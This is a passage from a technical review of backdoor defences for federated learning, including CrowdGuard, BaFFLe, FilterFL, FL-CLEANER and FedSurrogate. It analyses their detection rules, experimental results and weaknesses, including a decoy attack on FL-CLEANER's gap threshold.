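The client runs the global model $w_t$ and each client's model $w_k$ on every example $s$ in its data. For each layer $l$, it measures how far training has moved the layer's output $h_l$:

$$d_{k,l}(s) = \text{dist}\big(h_l(w_k,s),\, h_l(w_t,s)\big).$$

It does this with both Euclidean distance and cosine distance. These distances alone do not clearly separate poisoned models from honest ones, so client $j$ compares them with the distance for its own model, which it trusts:

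$$r = \frac{d_{k,l}(s)}{d_{j,l}(s)}, \qquad v = \text{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2.$$

Suppose the client's own training moved a layer's output by 2, while two other models moved it by 2.2 and 6. The ratios are 1.1 and 3, and their squared differences from 1 are 0.01 and 4. Squaring makes the larger deviation stand out much more.

The client averages these values separately for each class in its data. It then reduces each model to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of values that varies most between models. If all the models come from honest clients, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. The client compares the two sides using three statistical tests, for mean, variance and overall distribution, each at the 1% significance level. It also runs two checks for individual outliers.

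If any test or check raises an alarm, the client divides the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as suspicious and tests the rest again. Repeating this helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because the client can remove one group at a time. The client stops when there are no more alarms or when it has marked almost half of the models.

A single client will sometimes raise a false alarm. It runs three tests on both kinds of distance. If these six tests were independent, at least one would raise an alarm in about 6% of rounds even when every model came from an honest client. The outlier checks add to this rate. Voting can correct such errors if clients make different mistakes, but all clients test the same models, so their mistakes may coincide.

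### Preventing lying clients from deciding the result

With 20 clients, a simple majority vote would need 11 votes to reject a model. If 9 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything, the vote would reject a poisoned model only if all 11 honest clients recognise it.

CrowdGuard instead compares the clients' complete lists of votes. The server divides the lists into two clusters by similarity, discards the smaller cluster, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. In the example, the attackers' 9 lists form the smaller cluster. The larger cluster contains 10 correct honest lists and one with a mistake, so the server adopts the correct list.

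Rieger and colleagues tested each step separately. When two honest clients overlooked a poisoned model, choosing the most common list without clustering first let in every poisoned model, probably because 9 correct lists tied with 9 identical malicious ones. When some attackers voted to accept everything and others to reject everything, clustering alone also failed. Using both steps gave the right result in all five scenarios they tried.

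The second step works only if enough honest clients submit exactly the same list. Suppose there are 100 models and each honest client judges each one correctly with probability 97%, independently of the others. Only about 5% of honest lists would be completely correct, or two or three from 51 honest clients. A few attackers could then all submit the same nearly correct list, with one of their own models marked as benign, and that list might be the most common.

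### Experiments

The main experiment had 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, and each client's CIFAR-10 images came mainly from a single class. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify cars in front of a striped background. They poisoned 10% of their data and used constrain-and-scale to keep their models close to the global model. The table gives results for one round.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
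|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Auror | 80% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 91% |
| Accuracy checks by clients | 100% | 61.2% | – | – |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% | 100% | 0% |

Clean accuracy without an attack was also 62.0%. The fifth row shows an earlier defence in which clients test only the models' accuracy. It failed completely, which supports examining hidden layers.

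Rieger and colleagues then varied one condition at a time:

- Attackers made up from 5% to 45% of 20 clients, and from 1% to 49% of 100.
- Attackers poisoned between 10% and 90% of their data.
- The clients' data ranged from IID to a single class per client, and included Dirichlet distributions.
- The triggers were pixel patterns, unusual image features or whole classes, and some attacks planted two backdoors at once.
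- Two Byzantine attacks used random labels or trained the model to make more errors.

In all of these tests, CrowdGuard caught every attacker and rejected no honest client. It also succeeded on handwritten digits and in a test with ten clients, four of them malicious, where each client had data from a different class. That last test is difficult because no two clients have similar data.

CrowdGuard's one reported failure was in the first round of training from random parameters. According to the paper's text, it accepted every model, including the poisoned ones, but the results table gives a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%, which means it rejected them all. Backdoor success stayed at 0%, and CrowdGuard identified every client correctly from the next round onwards.

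Adaptive attackers tried to escape detection by either keeping their parameters close to the global model's or training an honest model first and copying its hidden-layer outputs. The first method was harder to detect, so the main experiment used it. A further test split the attackers into two groups, one poisoning 10% of its data and the other 30%. CrowdGuard caught all of them. Rieger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that attackers don't know other clients' data and so can't predict how their models will behave on it. This protection is probably weaker with IID data, because an attacker's own data then resemble everyone else's.

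The evidence for a false-positive rate of zero is stronger than in DeepSight's comparison with other defences. If each test covered one round, the tests included roughly 1,000 honest updates. None were wrongly rejected, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. CrowdGuard is meant mainly for small groups of institutions, such as hospitals. If one client in 20 is malicious, a rate of 0.3% still gives a precision of about 95%. But many of the tests differ from the main one in only one setting, and just one test, with 20 clients, had no attackers. Single-round tests also cannot show that recall stays perfect throughout training, which *FL-CLEANER* requires.

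### The cost of testing every model

Testing 20 models in an enclave took each client 29.5 seconds on average. Running the models on the client's data took 19.7 seconds of that, and attestation took 0.1 seconds. The same work took 18.1 seconds outside an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics processor.

This adds little time for hospitals that spend much longer on training, but the work grows quickly with the number of clients. Each client tests every model, so 20 clients run about 400 tests per round and 100 clients run about 10,000. Each of the 100 clients must download 100 models and, if the time per model stays the same, spend about two and a half minutes testing them. The test also stores about 94,000 numbers for every image and model, which may be too much for the enclaves in some devices.

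The server could ask only some clients to test the models, but attackers might then form a majority of the testers. If the server chooses 50 testers from 1,000 clients, this happens less than 0.1% of the time when 30% of clients are malicious and about 5% of the time when 40% are.

### BaFFLe: judging only the merged model

BaFFLe, an earlier defence by Andreina and colleagues, avoids the conflict with secure aggregation by testing only the merged model. The server sends this model and a series of recently accepted ones to randomly chosen clients. Each client uses its own data to calculate how often the model misses images of each class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to that class. If these error rates change much more than they did between earlier models, the client votes to reject the merged model.

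The server discards the whole round if enough clients vote against the new model. The number of votes required must be higher than the number of malicious testers, or they could block honest rounds on their own, but low enough for the honest testers to reach without help. With 10 testers, 3 of them malicious, it must be between 4 and 7, and towards the lower end if some honest clients have too little data to notice the attack.

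In tests with 10 testers and 5 votes needed for rejection, the clients caught every one-round backdoor on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, although none had examples with the trigger. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server tested the model without the clients, using 1% to 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. This is good evidence that data from many clients can make a better test than one small dataset on the server.

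These results used 20 earlier changes to the model for comparison. With 10, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the clients missed 20% to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how the data were divided. Performance depends heavily on this number, which the server must choose in advance.

Rejecting a round also discards the honest clients' work and lets the attacker try again. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 10 clients per round, about 65% of rounds include an attacker, and a perfect detector would discard all of those rounds. At a malicious share of 0.1%, it would discard only about 1% of rounds, so BaFFLe is better suited to systems with very few attackers.

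Rieger and colleagues retested BaFFLe against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10 and found a backdoor success rate of 80%, compared with 0% for CrowdGuard. They attribute this to BaFFLe's reliance on the models' final outputs, which a backdoor attacker tries to keep normal. But they started BaFFLe after 30 clean rounds starting at round 100, whereas Andreina and colleagues had waited at least 500 rounds because early models change too erratically. The comparison may therefore understate how well BaFFLe works later in training.

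### FilterFL: generated test images

In *FilterFL*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that a server can also create its own test images, so it needs no data from clients. An earlier version of their paper, *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (2023), describes three stages.

In the first stage, the server averages all the updates into a trial model and trains an image generator to find what this model has learned since the last round. For each class $c$, the generator looks for an image $x$ that minimises

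$$\gamma\,\text{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x)\big) + (1-\gamma)\big(1 - p_{\text{trial}}(c \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{trial}}$ are the probabilities that the old global model and the trial model give to the classes, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The first term is small if the old model gives all classes equal probability, and the second is small if the trial model gives class $c$ a high probability. If someone has planted a backdoor, the image for the attacker's chosen class should contain something like the trigger.

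But the trial model has also learned ordinary features, some of which may have come from an honest client with rare data. In the second stage, the server therefore looks for patterns that behave like triggers. It generates an image that, when added to pictures of other classes, makes the model classify them as class $c$. In the third stage, the server runs each client's model on these generated images and rejects any model that confidently assigns one to its intended class.

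The second stage was essential for honest clients. On traffic signs with IID data, leaving it out reduced clean accuracy from 96.4% to 85.5%, a drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to wrongful rejections. With very skewed data, backdoor success was 89.7% without the second stage and 0.5% with it.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, the complete defence reduced backdoor success from 92.8% to 2.5%, about the same as without an attack. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, the same as without an attack. Yang and colleagues report no recall or false-positive rate for these tests, so the results do not show how many honest clients the filter rejected.

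FilterFL also worked on handwritten digits when 80% of clients were malicious, with a backdoor success rate of 0.9%, though clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.8%. It can do without the honest majority that a server otherwise needs because it assumes instead that the previous global model is clean and that the trigger is easier to learn and more powerful than ordinary features. A Byzantine attack needs no trigger, so FilterFL offers no clear protection against one. The server also has to see each client's model, which violates CrowdGuard's privacy requirement unless the whole process runs in an enclave.

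### Independent tests

*BackFed*, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, does not include CrowdGuard, BaFFLe or FilterFL, so it neither confirms nor refutes CrowdGuard's perfect results. The closest defence it tests is BackdoorIndicator, in which the server adds an extra task, based on unrelated data, to the global model and later tests the clients' models on that task. The table shows how BackdoorIndicator and three other filters performed against a fixed-pattern trigger, and how many honest updates they rejected in rounds without an attacker.

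| Filter | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-10: recall | FEMNIST: precision | FEMNIST: recall | False-positive rate without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 5% |

When nobody was attacking, BackdoorIndicator rejected almost every honest update, and clean accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Running the models on test inputs therefore does not guarantee precision. Multi-Krum had a false-positive rate of zero because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. With no attackers, that number was zero, so Multi-Krum rejected no updates.

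The benchmark also revealed a kind of attack that filtering alone cannot stop. IBA adjusts its trigger to the current global model, exploiting features the model has learned from honest clients. It fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any attacker had sent a poisoned update. BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.3% of the malicious updates in this attack, along with most honest ones, yet backdoor success still reached 100%.

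A later study supports CrowdGuard's decision not to rely on any single client's judgement. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) study learning without a central server, where participants receive models directly from their neighbours. Each participant uses its own data to search these models for a small pattern that works as a trigger. With non-IID data, this search often wrongly flags honest models, because a model trained mostly on one class tends to favour that class.

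Biswas and colleagues reduce these errors by having neighbours compare the patterns they find. Neighbours find similar patterns when the trigger is real and different, random-looking ones when it is a false alarm. In their tests, backdoor success fell from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities. CrowdGuard's clients submit only a yes or no for each model, so the server cannot compare patterns. If most honest clients mistake the same unusual model for a poisoned one, their votes will cause it to be rejected.

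## FL-CLEANER (2025): catching every malicious update in every round

In CrowdGuard, clients test one another's models because the server has no data. In FL-CLEANER, the server has a small set of labelled test images and tests every model itself. For 50 clients, this takes 50 tests per round, compared with 2,500 if every client tests every model. Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux published a first version as *FedCLEAN* in January 2025 and had renamed it FL-CLEANER by September. FL-CLEANER needs no secure enclaves, but the server sees each client's model, which CrowdGuard's privacy requirement forbids.

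### A stricter list of requirements

Ben Ghali and colleagues set three requirements for a defence:

- It must block all Byzantine clients in any round.
- It must not disrupt training, so its precision must be high and clean accuracy must not change.
- It must lower the backdoor success rate.

FL-CLEANER credits its list of requirements to DeepSight but changes much of it. It adds a requirement to block every Byzantine client, and it makes high precision, which was one of DeepSight's design challenges, part of a requirement. Its backdoor requirement is weaker than DeepSight's. DeepSight requires the backdoor's success rate to fall to its level without an attack, whereas a drop from 90% to 60% would satisfy FL-CLEANER's wording.

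FL-CLEANER also drops DeepSight's requirement that the defence run without validation data or manual settings. Rieger and colleagues set that requirement because, in their intrusion-detection system, training for a new type of device starts automatically, and the server could get test data only if clients shared theirs. Dao and colleagues also object to defences that give the server clean data, because this contradicts the privacy federated learning promises. Public images or data from volunteers would avoid the privacy problem, but they may not resemble the clients' data.

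The requirement for perfect recall applies only to Byzantine attacks, because a Byzantine update can be of any size and missing even one can do lasting damage to the model. Honest updates, by contrast, can dilute a weak backdoor.

### Perfect recall over a whole training run

In the FL-CLEANER experiments, 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, so an average round contains 15 malicious updates. Over 50 rounds, the filter has to catch 750. If it misses each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none is

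$$(1-q)^{750}.$$

With a recall of 99.9%, $q$ is 0.001 and the chance is about 47%. Longer training makes the demand much harder to meet.

| Recall | Chance of no miss in 50 rounds | Chance of no miss in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 47% | 0.00003% |
| 99.99% | 93% | 22% |
| 99.999% | 99.3% | 86% |

To have a 99% chance of catching every malicious update over 50 rounds, the filter must miss no more than about one in 75,000. Supporting such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 225,000 malicious updates without a miss, or 300 runs of 50 rounds, which is more than an ordinary experiment can provide.

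Misses are probably not independent, since attackers who follow the same plan send similar updates. Suppose the filter works perfectly in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and accepts all 15 attackers' updates in the other. Its recall is still 99.9%, but the chance of a perfect run of 50 rounds is 95%, rather than the 47% expected if misses were independent. Average recall therefore does not determine how often a whole run succeeds. For a server that averages updates without limiting their size, the share of rounds with at least one miss would be more useful.

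### Turning a model into a score

FL-CLEANER scores models in much the same way as *FedCAM*, a defence that Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues presented in 2024. Both use activation maps, the outputs of a hidden layer for given images. Some older defences instead compared condensed versions of the models' parameters, but a backdoor may change these only slightly.

FedCAM's server scores the models in four steps:

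1. It runs each client's model on the same test images and records the activation maps $F_k$ from one hidden layer.
2. It calculates the geometric median of all the clients' maps, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
3. It subtracts this median from each client's maps.
4. It passes the result through an autoencoder and measures the error in the output.

The geometric median works like an ordinary median in many dimensions. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 but the median is 3. Subtracting the median leaves −2, −1, 0, 1 and 97, which makes the outlier easy to see. If most clients are honest, attackers cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest clients' maps.

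An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to restore the input from that code. It learns to do this well for inputs like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that an input is unusual. FedCAM's version also receives the correct label of each test image, which lets it learn what is normal for a three or a seven separately. If $Y$ is the list of labels and $R$ is the autoencoder, client $k$'s score is the mean squared error

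$$e_k = \text{MSE}\big(R(\hat F_k, Y),\, \hat F_k\big), \qquad \hat F_k = F_k - \text{GeoMed}(F_1,\dots,F_m).$$

The autoencoder needs examples of honest behaviour before any client has taken part. Bellafqira and colleagues obtain them by training a separate model on the server's test images and saving a copy after each pass. They centre the activation maps from these copies in the same way and train the autoencoder on them.

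These copies differ because they come from different stages of training on one dataset, whereas honest models in a real round are at the same stage and differ because their datasets do. Training on the copies therefore exposes the autoencoder to little of the variation that non-IID clients produce, so it may reconstruct their maps badly. Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM only on IID digits, while Ben Ghali and colleagues designed FL-CLEANER for non-IID data.

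The two kinds of attack also affect the score differently. According to Bellafqira and colleagues, detecting Byzantine attacks depends mainly on subtracting the median, while detecting backdoors depends mainly on the autoencoder and the labels. They acknowledge that a small change in parameters may hardly alter the maps if the network still works normally. A backdoored model is meant to work normally on ordinary images, and the server's test images do not contain the attacker's trigger. Good results against Byzantine attacks are therefore weak evidence that the score also detects backdoors.

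### The gap rule

FedCAM rejected every client whose error was above the round's average. This rule rejects somebody in almost every round, because some errors are above the average unless all are equal. If errors were evenly spread, it would reject about half of all honest clients.

FL-CLEANER looks for a gap instead. The server sorts the errors from lowest to highest, $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(m)}$, and admits clients in that order. It stops at the first gap for which

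$$e_{(i+1)} - e_{(i)} > 0.3\,\big(e_{(m)} - e_{(1)}\big),$$

and rejects everyone above it. The right-hand side is 30% of the range, the distance between the lowest and highest errors.

Suppose six clients have errors of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.019, 0.090 and 0.100, and the last two are malicious. The range is 0.090, so the limit is 0.027. The first three gaps are at most 0.004, but the next is 0.071, which exceeds the limit, so the server accepts the four honest clients and blocks both attackers.

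In another round there are five clients, all honest, with errors of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.019 and 0.021. The range is 0.011 and the limit is 0.0033. The gap between 0.015 and 0.019 is 0.004, so the server blocks the last two clients, although their errors are tiny compared with an attacker's. If a sixth client with an error of 0.100 joins this round, the limit rises to 0.027, and the server accepts all five honest clients and blocks only the sixth. Honest clients can therefore be at greater risk of rejection in a round without attackers, because a crude attack widens the range and raises the limit.

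The defence wrongly rejects honest updates less often in larger rounds, because having more errors in the same range leaves smaller gaps between them. Five errors leave four gaps averaging 25% of the range, so one of them often exceeds the 30% limit. Fifty errors leave 49 gaps averaging about 2%. If honest errors are spread evenly at random, the chance that an attack-free round contains a gap above the limit is 99% with 5 clients, 50% with 10, 3% with 20 and about two in a million with 50. A consortium of ten hospitals therefore could not safely use the setting that works for the 50 clients in the experiments.

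Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A few clients with rare data may have much higher errors than the rest, and adding more ordinary clients does not fill the gap. If the errors of 50 honest clients follow an exponential distribution, in which larger errors are steadily rarer, the highest is far enough from the others to be rejected in about 24% of rounds. For example, if 49 clients have errors between 0.010 and 0.021 and one has an error of 0.030, the server rejects that client.

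The 30% limit is a compromise between catching attackers and keeping honest clients. If all attackers have the same error, the rule catches them only when that error exceeds the highest honest one by at least $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the spread of the honest errors, where $\lambda$ is the limit as a share of the range. The table compares this required gap with the risk to honest clients, assuming 50 evenly spread errors.

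| Gap limit | Distance needed to catch attackers | Chance of rejecting someone in an attack-free round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of the honest spread | 29% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 43% | 0.0002% |
| 50% | 100% | practically zero |

At 30%, a group of attackers can have errors that exceed every honest client's by up to 43% of the honest spread and still pass. That may not matter against a crude Byzantine attack, whose errors fall far outside the honest range, but it matters more for backdoored models that handle ordinary images almost normally.

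### Byzantine attacks and honest clients

Ben Ghali and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes). The 100 clients held non-IID data, and 30 of them were malicious. FL-CLEANER had 100% recall against all four Byzantine attacks, so it met its strictest requirement in these tests.

If each attack ran for 50 rounds on both datasets, the filter caught about 6,000 malicious updates without a miss. That is compatible with a miss rate of up to about one in 2,000. At that rate, another 50-round run would have about a 69% chance of being perfect, assuming misses are independent. The result is good evidence that the filter recognises these attacks, but it cannot show that the filter will catch every future malicious update.

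Without an attack, FL-CLEANER rejected less than 1% of honest clients. Dao and colleagues found far higher rates for FLAME and DeepSight, although their benchmark used harder images and only ten clients per round. A rate below 1% also fits the example with exponentially distributed errors, where the server rejects an honest client in roughly a quarter of rounds, but usually only one out of 50. The same rate would result if a single client with rare data were rejected almost every time it took part.

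With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is about 98% when 30% of clients are malicious, as in these tests, but only 50% when 1% are. MNIST digits are also easy to classify, and most honest models soon process them in similar ways. More varied images could make honest clients' errors vary more, and tests on these two datasets don't show how well the filter would work on them.

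### Low backdoor success in a ruined model

The backdoor experiments show why backdoor success means little on its own. Under one attack on MNIST, FLAME reduced backdoor success to 0%, but the model's clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what it would get by giving the same answer to every image.

An accuracy of exactly 9.8% suggests that the model labelled every image "0", since 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are zeros. (A model that always answers "4" scores 9.82%.) In common machine learning software, a model whose parameters have overflowed into invalid values also answers "0" to everything, so training may have broken down. If the attacker had chosen the answer the model always gave, the same useless model would have had a backdoor success rate of 100%.

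FLAME therefore lowered backdoor success in this test but failed to preserve accuracy, and a loss of accuracy is what a Byzantine attacker aims for.

A low attack success rate is also weak evidence that a defence works if the attack fails without one. In one undefended test, the distributed attack, which splits a trigger among several clients, succeeded only 6.1% of the time. On MNIST, the Neurotoxin attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time without a defence. Neurotoxin plants its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that honest training erases it more slowly.

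Success rates as low as 6.1% and 9.1% may not indicate a working backdoor. If a test puts the trigger on images from all ten classes, about 10% of those images already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10%. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of distributed backdoors with new experiments, leaves these images out when calculating the success rate. With either method, a defence has little room to lower such rates, so these two cases cannot show that FL-CLEANER reduces backdoor success.

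Dao and colleagues also saw the distributed attack fail on simple images. On the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, under plain averaging, it succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for an attack in which every malicious client used the whole trigger. They attribute the failure to random selection, because clients holding the different pieces of the trigger rarely take part together. This explanation fits the FL-CLEANER experiments less well, because the server drew half of all clients each round. If the 30 attackers had divided four pieces evenly, about 98% of rounds would have included every piece.

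Too little local training is a more likely cause. Lian and colleagues gave each of four attackers one piece of the trigger and trained small image classifiers with 100 clients. When the attackers made only two passes over their data per round, the success rate stayed below 80% in 7 of 10 models on MNIST and 5 of 10 on FashionMNIST. With four or six passes, the backdoor worked in at least four of five runs. To test a defence fairly, researchers should therefore first tune the attack until it works with no defence in place.

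Tests of the distributed attack should also measure each piece of the trigger separately. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece succeeded at a median of 86% of the full trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. Lian and colleagues conclude that training on separate pieces creates several partly working triggers. A defence that lowers the full trigger's success rate might therefore leave one of the pieces effective, which a test of the full trigger alone would not reveal. None of the 15 earlier papers they examined had tested the pieces separately.

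Neurotoxin's weakness may have a different cause. Dao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the attack depends heavily on whether the attackers share a dataset. Attackers with separate data choose different parameters for the backdoor, so their updates reinforce one another less. Attackers who each hold their own portion of non-IID data would face this problem.

On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, FLDetector kept higher clean accuracy than FL-CLEANER by checking whether each client's updates are consistent over time. This does not make FLDetector the better defence against backdoors, since a filter that accepts every backdoored update can also keep clean accuracy high. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, FLDetector had the same precision and recall against five very different attacks, which suggests that its decisions had little to do with the attack. Still, FL-CLEANER is required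 to leave accuracy unchanged, and FLDetector's result suggests that it lost some accuracy on FashionMNIST.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Ben Ghali and colleagues assume that attackers know everything about the defence. Such attackers would know that their own errors help set the range, and could use one malicious client as a decoy.

In the round with errors of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.019, 0.090 and 0.100, the filter caught both attackers. If a third attacker joins and sends a heavily distorted model with an error of 1.0, the range becomes 0.99 and the limit rises to 0.297. The gap of 0.071 between the honest clients and the first two attackers is then below the limit, so the server accepts those two and blocks only the third. In a round with 15 attackers, one such decoy could get the other 14 accepted.

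Any Byzantine attack that successfully used such a decoy would have caused misses, so the 100% recall implies that none of the four attacks tested exploited this weakness, even though the threat model allows it. The same reasoning applies to attackers who keep their errors just above the honest ones. Neurotoxin and the distributed attack also don't exploit knowledge of the filter, since neither adjusts the model's activation maps to lower its score.

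The server could counter a decoy by removing the rejected clients and applying the rule again. Without the decoy, the limit falls back to 0.027 and the server catches the other two attackers. But repeating the rule can also reject honest clients. In the example with five honest clients, the first pass leaves errors of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.015. The limit is then 0.0015, so the second pass rejects everyone except the client with the lowest error. Basing the limit on the distance between the lowest error and the median would be safer against decoys, since an honest majority protects the median. This rule would still need testing with non-IID data, because honest clients with rare data could again exceed the limit.

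Attackers could also aim for a low score by adding a penalty during training for activation maps that differ from those of an honestly trained model. CrowdGuard caught attackers who copied hidden-layer outputs in this way, but its clients judged the models on many private datasets, whereas FL-CLEANER judges all models on one small set of images. In FedCAM the server keeps these images secret, which makes copying harder. With digits or clothing, though, an attacker's own images may be similar enough to show how an honest model would respond. A convincing test of the first requirement would give attackers similar images, let them optimise against the score, and count the rounds in which at least one attacker's update is accepted.

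## FedSurrogate (2026): reducing the harm of wrong exclusions

FL-CLEANER prioritises catching every malicious update. FedSurrogate, a backdoor defence from May 2026, focuses more on the honest clients that a filter rejects by mistake. FedSurrogate argues that current filters reject too many of these clients when data are non-IID, and that this lowers clean accuracy even when the filters also catch the attackers.

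FedSurrogate aims to stop backdoors, preserve clean accuracy when clients' data differ, and do no harm in rounds without an attack. It reconsiders suspected clients and keeps part of the updates that it still rejects.

### Comparing only the layers where clients disagree

A malicious update may differ from honest ones in only a few layers of the network. If the server compares whole updates, millions of parameters in the other layers can hide the difference. FedSurrogate therefore scores each layer by how much the clients' updates to it differ in direction. A simple score of this kind is the average cosine distance over all pairs of clients:

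$$D_\ell = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_j^\ell \cdot \Delta_k^\ell}{\lVert\Delta_j^\ell\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k^\ell\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_k^\ell$ is the part of client $k$'s update for layer $\ell$. If the average distance is 0.1 in an early layer and 0.6 in the last one, the last layer separates the clients better.

In each round, the server selects a few critical layers, where the clients' updates disagree strongly, and uses only those layers to cluster the clients into a trusted group and a suspect group. Honest clients with rare data can still end up among the suspects, because their updates also differ most in certain layers. For example, a client that has only images of sevens changes the last layer of a digit recogniser in an unusual way.

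### Restoring suspected clients

The second stage corrects errors in both groups. The server scores each client by how well the direction of its update aligns with other updates in the critical layers, and accumulates these scores over several rounds. It removes clients with suspicious scores from the trusted group and restores suspects whose scores suggest they are honest.

A simplified rule shows why the history helps. Let $a_t$ be the cosine similarity between a suspect's update and the average trusted update in round $t$, and let the running score be

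$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + 0.5\,a_t.$$

Suppose the server restores a suspect once its score exceeds 0.4, and the first score is simply $a_1$.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client: alignment | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Honest client: running score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Attacker: alignment | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attacker: running score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

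The honest client looks worse than the attacker in the first round, but the server restores it in the third. Like other defences that rely on a client's history, FedSurrogate helps little when clients take part only once or twice.

FedSurrogate uses the median score among suspects as the limit for restoring them, instead of a fixed limit. This is meant to make the method strict when most suspects are attackers and lenient when most are honest. An honest majority among all clients does not protect this median, because most suspects may still be attackers.

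### Replacing part of a rejected update

The server does not discard the clients that remain under suspicion. For each one, it finds the trusted client with the most similar critical layers, called the donor. It then copies the donor's critical layers into the suspect's model and leaves the other layers unchanged. If $f$ is the suspect, $d$ its donor and $L^*$ the set of critical layers, the resulting model is

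$$\tilde w_f^\ell = \begin{cases} w_d^\ell & \text{if } \ell \in L^*,\\ w_f^\ell & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The server then takes a weighted average of all the models. Trusted models have a weight of 1, restored models 0.7 and partly replaced models 0.3. With 14 trusted models, 2 restored and 4 partly replaced, the weights add up to 16.6, so each trusted model makes up about 6% of the average, each restored one 4.2% and each partly replaced one 1.8%.

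### Results on four image datasets

The main experiments divided the data among 20 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$. Four clients were malicious, and all 20 took part in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data and made five passes over their data per round, compared with two for honest clients.

The table covers the distributed attack, Neurotoxin and a full-trigger attack, in which every malicious client uses the whole trigger. Each cell under an attack gives the false-positive rate, followed by backdoor success. The last three columns give clean accuracy averaged over the attacks. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes.

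| Dataset | Full trigger | Distributed | Neurotoxin | Plain averaging | FedSurrogate | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.1% / 0.09% | 1.1% / 0.08% | 1.2% / 0.11% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.1% / 0.17% | 1.2% / 0.18% | 1.2% / 0.14% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% / 1.59% | 5.2% / 1.66% | 8.3% / 2.06% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% / 0.24% | 2.3% / 0.18% | 7.9% / 0.31% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 56.8% |

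FedSurrogate kept its false-positive rate below 10% and the backdoor success rate below 2.1% in all twelve tests. Its average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 0.1 percentage points on MNIST to 3.1 on CIFAR-100. It detected between 98.8% and 100% of malicious updates, so it missed at most about 5 of the 400 in a run. Those misses would violate FL-CLEANER's requirement for Byzantine attacks, but they were too rare to establish a backdoor in these tests.

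FLAME was the closest competitor that also stopped the backdoors on all four datasets, but it wrongly rejected 31% to 32% of honest updates. Its majority-cluster rule probably explains why this rate hardly varied. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster it can accept has 11 members. If all 11 are honest, FLAME rejects the other 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%.

Every reported run of FedSurrogate included attackers. The only attack-free runs used plain averaging, so the results provide no direct evidence that FedSurrogate is harmless in rounds without an attack.

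### How much accuracy wrong exclusions cost

FedSurrogate argues that excluding honest clients does much more harm when the remaining clients cannot replace their data. Its best support comes from tests of another filter, Snowball, in a shortened version without the usual warm-up stage. On non-IID data, Snowball wrongly rejected almost 88% of honest updates, or about 14 of 16 honest clients. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.9%, about 35 points below plain averaging. On IID data, the gap was only 5 points.

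FLAME's results are less clear. FedSurrogate attributes FLAME's low accuracy to the rejection of honest clients, but on CIFAR-100 FLAME lost 11.5 points with IID data, almost as much as the 13.0 it lost with non-IID data. Clients with IID data are interchangeable, so excluding a few should not lower accuracy that much. Clipping or noise probably caused much of the loss, so lower false-positive rates alone would not have recovered it.

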